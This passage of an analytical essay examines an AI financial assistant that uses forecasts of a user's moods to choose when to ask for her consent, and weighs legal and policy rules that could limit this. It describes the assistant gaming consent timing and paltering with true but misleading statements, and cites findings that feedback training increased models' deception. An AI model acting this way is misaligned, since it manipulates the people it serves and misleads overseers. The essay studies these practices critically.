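A defender will dispute the third step. Healey distinguishes two kinds of control that consent might give a person. Causal control means that others won't act unless she agrees, and normative control means that she decides whether they would wrong her by acting. Dana keeps both. The assistant never invests without her yes, and nobody else's yes is enough if the account requires hers. She can also refuse on the evening it asks, or tell it at any time never to ask again.

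But people want more from control than a veto; they also want what happens to depend on how much they want it. To see how selection affects this, suppose that the assistant's forecast is perfect, so Dana hears one question and never has to refuse, and that each day is a single moment, independent of the others.

| How often Dana would agree | Chance of a yes if asked once on a fixed date | Chance of a yes within 30 days if the assistant picks the day | Chance within a year if it picks the day |
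|---|---|---|---|
| Nine days in ten | 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| One day in ten | 10% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| One day in a hundred | 1% | 26% | 97% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the assistant must ask on a fixed date, the chance of a yes rises with the person's willingness. If it can pick any day in a year, someone who would nearly always refuse is about as likely to give permission as someone who would nearly always agree. In effect, the assistant has replaced "Do you want this?" with "Is there any day on which you wouldn't refuse?"

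The last row supports a reply to the argument. A holder who would always refuse keeps full control, because no forecast can find circumstances in which they would agree. Forgery and coercion, by contrast, can defeat even the most determined person. Dana could join the last row by deciding always to refuse, and a defender might say that if she cares about her savings, she should settle on a policy and stick to it.

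This reply works well for firm convictions but is less convincing for matters on which people are undecided, and people are allowed to be undecided about most things. Dana also has little reason to adopt a firm policy against a plan that nobody has mentioned to her. And if a holder can keep control only by never wavering, she has lost the freedom to agree on some days and not others, because an asker can wait for the day she is most likely to agree.

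Another reply is that a fixed date gives Dana no more control than one the assistant chooses, since a fixed date is a matter of luck and she picks neither. That is true, but luck has no aims and doesn't work against her usual wishes. She refuses nine times in ten, so if the question comes at random, the savings end up where she would want them on most days nine times in ten. If the assistant can choose any day within a month, this happens 4% of the time. Her usual wishes aren't always the best guide to what she wants, as the considered Sunday yes showed, so these figures don't show that a random date always serves her better. They do show that when the assistant chooses the day, the timing serves the assistant's aims.

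The loss is easiest to see over many requests. Suppose the assistant makes 40 proposals in a year, on matters such as insurance, subscriptions and data sharing, and Dana would accept each one on one day in ten. If asked on fixed dates, she would accept about four. If the assistant can forecast her answers perfectly and has up to a month to choose the day for each proposal, she will accept about 38. Each yes may be valid and each stake small, so no single decision gives her much to complain about, but by December her household runs almost entirely as the assistant proposed.

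### More than control

Healey himself thinks the Gate Opener Model leaves something out. He imagines a woman, Mary, who can raise a barrier whenever she doesn't want her husband Ted to touch her. She has complete causal control over whether he touches her, and she also decides whether his touch would wrong her. But Ted gives her consent no weight in his decisions, and something is clearly wrong between them. Healey concludes that consent also matters because it lets people share an understanding that each treats the other's consent as a constraint when deciding how to act.

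The selective asker is much better than Ted, since it won't act without a yes. But a friend who realised that Dana would turn a plan down nine times in ten would usually conclude that she didn't much want it, and might drop the plan or ask what bothered her about it. The assistant uses her expected refusal only to decide when to ask, and still pursues the plan. If she doesn't know this, she and the assistant also lack the shared understanding that Healey describes.

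This suggests a duty that could support a complaint about asking. Someone who needs your permission should treat your likely refusal as a reason against the plan, not merely as a reason to ask later. Such a duty can't bind everyone equally. Healey argues for his view mainly in close relationships such as friendship, and he says that what people owe one another in deliberation varies with the relationship. A salesman who waits for a better day owes his customer little of this kind. The bank that runs the assistant Dana uses to manage her money owes her much more. The duty falls on the bank because it is doubtful whether software can recognise anyone's consent in Healey's sense. So the pattern can be wrong even if each yes is valid, most plausibly where the asker is supposed to be working for the person whose permission is needed. Dana's yes still permits the investment, but her complaint is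 about how the bank treated her on the days when its assistant didn't ask.

### Selected yeses as proof of support

An asker can also use the yes as evidence that the holder is in favour. Suppose Luis asks the assistant whether Dana is in favour, and it replies, "I asked her once and she agreed straight away." The reply is true, but it will mislead Luis if he doesn't know that the assistant chose a moment when it expected her to agree.

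Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this kind of conduct paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. For example, a seller whose car has twice failed to start might answer a question about problems by saying that it started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Paltering differs from a lie of commission, which uses a false statement, and from a lie of omission, in which someone fails to correct a mistake. If Luis had assumed on his own that Dana was keen and the assistant had said nothing, that would have been an omission.

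In one experiment, 80 students played the seller of a property that was worth far more if the buyer planned commercial development. The buyer, who worked for the researchers, did plan it. When the seller asked about this, the buyer told the truth, lied, or misled the seller with true remarks such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1–7) |
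|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Paltering | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Paltering misled the sellers about as effectively as lying did. The sellers trusted all three buyers about equally until they learned the truth, and then trusted the palterer and the liar much less.

People who palter judge it more kindly than the people they mislead do. In an online negotiation in the same paper, buyers instructed to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers rated it at 2.8. In another experiment, participants imagined paltering to sell a car and rated their own ethics lower if the buyer had asked about the engine (2.7) than if the buyer had only assumed it had problems (3.4). Luis's direct question would therefore make the assistant's answer look worse.

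Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* lists who collected the data for each study in the paper, as part of a project on the work of Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors. Three of her co-authors say she was involved only in a pilot survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. None of the results above come from that survey.

Companies can palter with totals as well as single answers. If a bank gave a regulator its assistant's inflated acceptance rate, the figure would be true but would make the plan look more popular than it is. Whether the bank is paltering depends on what it knows. A manager who doesn't know how the assistant chooses when to ask is making a mistake, though she could have avoided it by finding out. The gap between palterers' and targets' ratings suggests that a manager who does know may still feel she has been fairly honest.

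An assistant might palter without being told to. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that said a fund had historically shown strong returns but left out its high risks. The paper reports that training on human feedback made paltering more frequent and more harmful in two small models. In a simulated shop, one of those models claimed that a product had the feature a customer wanted in 12% of cases where it knew otherwise, and in 68% after training for user satisfaction. Those were outright false claims, and the models are old by now, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would palter. But the incentive is similar, since a model rewarded for satisfied users or for yeses gains by leaving a favourable impression.

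An assistant can also mislead someone by citing their own earlier yes. Suppose Dana grants standing permission in March, then sees a loss in November and asks why her money is in shares. "You approved this in March" would be true, but it would suggest that she had settled the question, when the assistant could tell from its records that she would have refused on most other days in March.

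## Rules for asking that limit the forecaster's advantage

Courts and lawmakers already limit when people may ask for things. Some of these limits apply after a refusal, some after an event such as an accident, and some after a yes. A selective asker who forecasts well is rarely refused, so the limits that apply after a refusal rarely restrain them.

### Waiting after a refusal

Under *Edwards v. Arizona*, if a suspect in custody asks for a lawyer, courts presume that any later waiver the police prompt is involuntary. In *Maryland v. Shatzer* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this presumption ends once the suspect has been out of police custody for 14 days. In 2003, a detective went to a Maryland prison to question Michael Shatzer, who was already serving a sentence there, about a new allegation. Shatzer wouldn't talk without a lawyer, so the detective left. When another detective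 came in 2006, Shatzer signed a waiver of his rights and incriminated himself. The Court held that his return to ordinary prison life after the first visit counted as leaving police custody.

Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that the pressure of custody mounts, and police could use it to badger a suspect into changing his mind. In 14 days out of custody, he can get used to normal life again, talk to friends and a lawyer, and shake off its effects. Justice Thomas objected that this didn't explain why the period should be 14 days instead of ten or a hundred. The majority wanted a definite number because police need to know in advance when they may try again.

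Scalia stressed that a detective who comes back is only asking the suspect's permission to question him. He thought a suspect who now agrees has probably deliberated further in familiar surroundings. That inference is reasonable if the detective comes back on an arbitrary day. But a detective who could forecast the suspect's moods could pick a day when he was likely to agree, and the suspect would then be agreeing partly because of the choice of day. The 14-day rule wouldn't prevent that, and it doesn't protect a suspect who has never asked for a lawyer.

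California has a longer wait for businesses that trade in personal data. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require a business to wait at least 12 months before asking a consumer who has opted out of the sale or sharing of her data to consent to it. The same wait applies if she has limited the use of her sensitive data. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) gave no reason for the length of the wait, explaining only that it was repeating the statute to keep all the requirements in one place. An older version of the statute, reproduced in Justia's *2019 California Code* (2019), comes closest to giving a reason. It required businesses to "respect the consumer's decision to opt-out for at least 12 months". The 2020 ballot measure that amended the law had the broader aim of putting consumers on a more equal footing with businesses,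 according to the text published by Californians for Consumer Privacy.

Suppose similar rules applied to Dana's assistant, with the same forecaster as before and each day treated as one independent moment. The table shows the chance that the assistant gets her standing permission within 30 days.

| Rule after a refusal | Assistant that asks whenever it may | Selective assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 96% | 94% |
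| 14-day wait | 27% | 81% |
| 12-month wait | 10% | 66% |

The 12-month wait leaves an assistant without a forecast little chance of getting permission, because its first question will probably get a no. The selective assistant's first question gets a yes two times in three, in which case the rule never applies. Without the rule, the forecast spared Dana's assistant refusals but got it no extra permissions, while under the rule it makes the assistant more than six times as likely to get permission. The assistant could also respond to the rule by asking only on the days when its forecast is highest.

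Waiting rules also differ in what a refusal covers. The *Edwards* presumption still holds if the police ask about a different crime or if a different police force asks. California's wait applies only to the business the consumer opted out from. If Dana's refusal covered only one plan, the assistant could ask again the next week about a slightly different one.

California does let consumers refuse before they are asked, a protection that selective solicitation can't avoid as easily. They can set their browser or device to send an opt-out signal, which businesses must treat as a valid request, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. Businesses also can't take the signal's later absence as consent. If Dana could tell her assistant in January never to raise investing with her, her refusal would be on record even if the assistant never asked. But she would have to think of investing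 herself, and she would lose the chance to agree on a clear Sunday.

The rules also contain an exception that would help a forecaster. If a consumer who has opted out starts a transaction that requires the sale of her data, the business may tell her so and explain how to opt back in, even within the 12 months. The exception makes sense, since otherwise she couldn't get what she had asked for, but it also lets the business ask when she most wants something from it.

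### Waiting after an event

A rule that applies after an event can restrict even an asker's first request. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc* (1995), a lawyer referral service challenged a Florida rule that barred lawyers from sending targeted letters to accident victims or their relatives for 30 days after the accident. The Court upheld the rule by five votes to four. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Florida Bar v. Went for It, Inc* lists the two interests the Court accepted as the victims' privacy and the reputation of the bar.

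In a survey the Florida Bar commissioned, 45% of people who had received lawyers' letters thought the letters were meant "to take advantage of gullible or unstable people". But the majority relied mainly on privacy and on the damage to the profession, not on a claim that grieving people give impaired consent. The majority had reason to be careful, because Kentucky had lost an earlier case after defending a broader ban with untested claims about overreaching. So the decision doesn't establish that a client who signed up in the first week would have given invalid consent, even though the rule looks like a guard against badly timed consent. A court would have to decide that question under doctrines such as undue influence.

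The majority's reasoning about targeting is more useful here. Florida still let lawyers send untargeted letters to everyone, and some would inevitably reach a bereaved family in the week of a funeral. Justice O'Connor called such a letter different in kind, because its sender doesn't knowingly intrude on anyone's grief. On this view, a sender can wrong someone by choosing her for a letter she might have received anyway. This supports objecting more to an assistant that chooses to ask in the week of the funeral than to one whose fixed date for asking happens to fall in it.

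The referral service objected that the ban kept useful information from victims who were ready to hire a lawyer, while insurers were free to approach them. The majority answered that the ban was short, that victims could find lawyers through television, billboards and the telephone directory, and that nobody had produced a case in which it had caused such harm. It also refused to make the rule depend on the severity of each person's injury or grief, because it couldn't see how anyone would draw that line. A fixed ban also helps against a forecaster, because the 30 days apply whatever the sender predicts.

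For Dana, a similar rule would prevent requests at the worst moments and few others. Suppose it barred the assistant from asking whenever she was exhausted. We assumed that she is exhausted 5% of the time and would say yes at half of those moments. Under this rule, a perfect forecaster's chance of getting a yes within 30 days would fall from 96% to 90%. A real rule would lower it less, because it could cover only events that others can observe, such as a death or an accident, and not a bad night's sleep.

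### Changing one's mind after a yes

A cooling-off period starts after someone says yes, so an asker can't avoid it by asking only when a yes is likely. The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive (2011) gives people 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made at a distance or away from a trader's premises. Its stated reasons are that distance buyers can't see the goods beforehand, and that sellers away from their premises may surprise customers or put psychological pressure on them. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule for door-to-door sales gives buyers three business days to cancel. Surprise depends partly on timing, so the directive's reasons are closer to Dana's case than the Supreme Court's are.

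If Dana reconsidered the plan on a random day of the 14-day cooling-off period, she would cancel it nine times in ten. But if she forgets to reconsider it, the permission stands, and the assistant has no reason to remind her. She can already revoke a standing permission at any time, so a cooling-off period adds little beyond letting her undo what the assistant has done in the meantime. European law excludes financial products whose price moves with the market from the right to cancel, presumably because customers could otherwise wait to see whether the price fell. So she couldn't hand back an investment that had lost money.

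The length of the period also matters if moods last. If Dana's willing spells last ten days on average, as in the earlier example, she would still be in favour 73% of the time after three days and 27% of the time after 14 days. A three-day period would often end before she had returned to her usual view.

### Taking the choice away from the asker

Other rules could act on the forecast more directly. The next table applies them to the selective assistant, again over 30 days. It assumes that the assistant may repeat a request unless the rule forbids it and, as before, that full disclosure reduces the share of days on which Dana would agree from one in ten to one in fifty.

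| Rule | Chance of a lasting permission | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | |
| One request, on a date fixed in advance or drawn at random | 10% | The question may come at a bad time |
| Reconfirmation on a random later date | 9% | A second question after each yes |
| Both owners must agree, each on a day the assistant picks | 94% | The more reluctant owner can always block the plan |
| Both owners must agree, on one preset date | 4% | The same, plus a badly timed question for two people |
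| A log of the days when the assistant withheld its request | 94% | A lasting record of Dana's moods |
| Disclosure that the assistant chose the moment by forecast | 42% | Longer requests |

A preset date is a practical version of the counterfactual construction from the career problem, because it ties the question to a default the asker doesn't control. A random date does the same if someone else draws it. Dana's yes is then as informative to Luis as it seems.

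A random date may not suit Dana, who would be exhausted one time in twenty and often busy otherwise. An assistant could postpone the question when she was tired, but its judgement of what counts as tired could drift towards whatever made a yes more likely. It would be safer for Dana to name a time that suits her, such as Sunday mornings, and for the rule to pick the Sunday at random. She could then consider the question properly, and the assistant would not influence which week it came.

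A random date also needs a limit on repeats, because an assistant that could ask on a random day every week would almost certainly get a yes within a year. A wait after refusal provides that limit, and the two rules work much better together than either does alone. Dana refuses most randomly timed questions, so a 12-month wait would hold the assistant to about one chance in ten of a yes each year.

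Reconfirmation lets the assistant choose when to ask first, but it must ask again at a time it didn't choose. Unlike a cooling-off period, reconfirmation ends the permission if Dana doesn't respond. The interval has to be long enough for her mood to change. If her moods come in ten-day spells, a check the next day would rarely catch a change. California requires consumers who opt back in to the sale of their data to make a request and then confirm it separately, but it sets no interval between the two steps. A consumer can complete both in the same minute, so the rule protects her against accidental opt-ins but hardly at all against a passing mood.

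Reconfirmation also takes more of Dana's time. In the earlier example of 40 proposals a year, a selective assistant with a perfect forecast asks her roughly 38 questions. Checking each yes would raise that to 76 and leave about four permissions. Reconfirming is plainly too much for €20 purchases, but it seems reasonable for a standing permission over savings, where answering one more question would give her control over a year of investments.

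If every holder must agree, the assistant can't avoid Dana by asking only Luis, which the rule in *Randolph* couldn't prevent. But the assistant can still wait to ask each of them on a good day. A lighter rule would let either owner agree but require the assistant to tell the other at once, with time to object before any money moved. Dana could then refuse even if the assistant had asked only Luis, although a notice she doesn't read would protect her no better than a cooling-off period.

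### Making the selection visible

A log and a disclosure leave the assistant free to choose when and whom to ask. The log would list the days on which the assistant had a request ready but held it back, along with its forecasts. Luis could then see that Dana's yes came after eight days of silence, and a regulator could compare the customers a bank approached with those it passed over. The assistant could still get its yes, but it could no longer present it as typical.

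The log would also record when Dana is easiest to persuade, so it could be a target for theft. There may also be no forecast to log, because an assistant trained directly on yeses could learn when to ask without ever producing an explicit one. A good salesman, similarly, may time his requests well without being able to explain how.

Checking results avoids both difficulties. A rule could require the assistant to send one request in ten on a random date, as Chrome shows some prompts at full size whatever its model predicts. If customers like Dana accepted 67 of 100 requests at chosen moments and about ten of 100 at random ones, an auditor would see the selection without reading the forecasts. Customers would get some badly timed requests, but far fewer than if every request were sent at random.

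Disclosure changes the odds more than a log does, because Dana sees it before she answers. Under the assumption above, which is a guess, it cuts the chance of a yes within 30 days from 94% to 42%. The effect would probably weaken with use, because people would learn to skip the sentence if every app announced that it had chosen its moment. Like showing both wordings of a risk, disclosure also leaves the assistant free to choose when and whom to ask.

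### What AI developers require of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive or irreversible action. This ties the timing of a question to the stakes rather than to the expected answer. The constitution also directs Claude to check consequential approvals against other information, and to treat an approval relayed by an AI agent that lacks the authority to give it only as a report that someone approved.

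The constitution rules out manipulation that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases, and it rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis or misleading implication, which covers much of how a request is worded. Businesses that deploy Claude may not use it to exploit users' emotions against their interests, which would plausibly protect Dana in the week of the funeral. For a Wednesday when Dana is undecided, the closest provision is a rule of thumb that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Claude might well be uncomfortable disclosing "I waited until you were likely to agree." But the rule depends on the model recognising that waiting is a way of influencing people, which a defender of the assistant would deny.

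The September 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* bars a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or through selective emphasis. Whether this covers Dana's assistant is debatable, because the wish for more yeses is the bank's agenda. For long tasks done with little supervision, the *Model Spec* requires an agreed scope, which includes what the model must consult the user about and a condition under which it must stop unless the user renews the scope.

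None of these provisions directly addresses using a predicted yes to choose when or whom to ask. The agreed stopping condition comes closest, because it makes a permission lapse at a point the user set in advance. Suppose Dana's standing permission ran out on 1 December. She would renew it one time in ten if the assistant had to ask that day, but more than nine times in ten if it could ask on any day in November and forecast her answers well.
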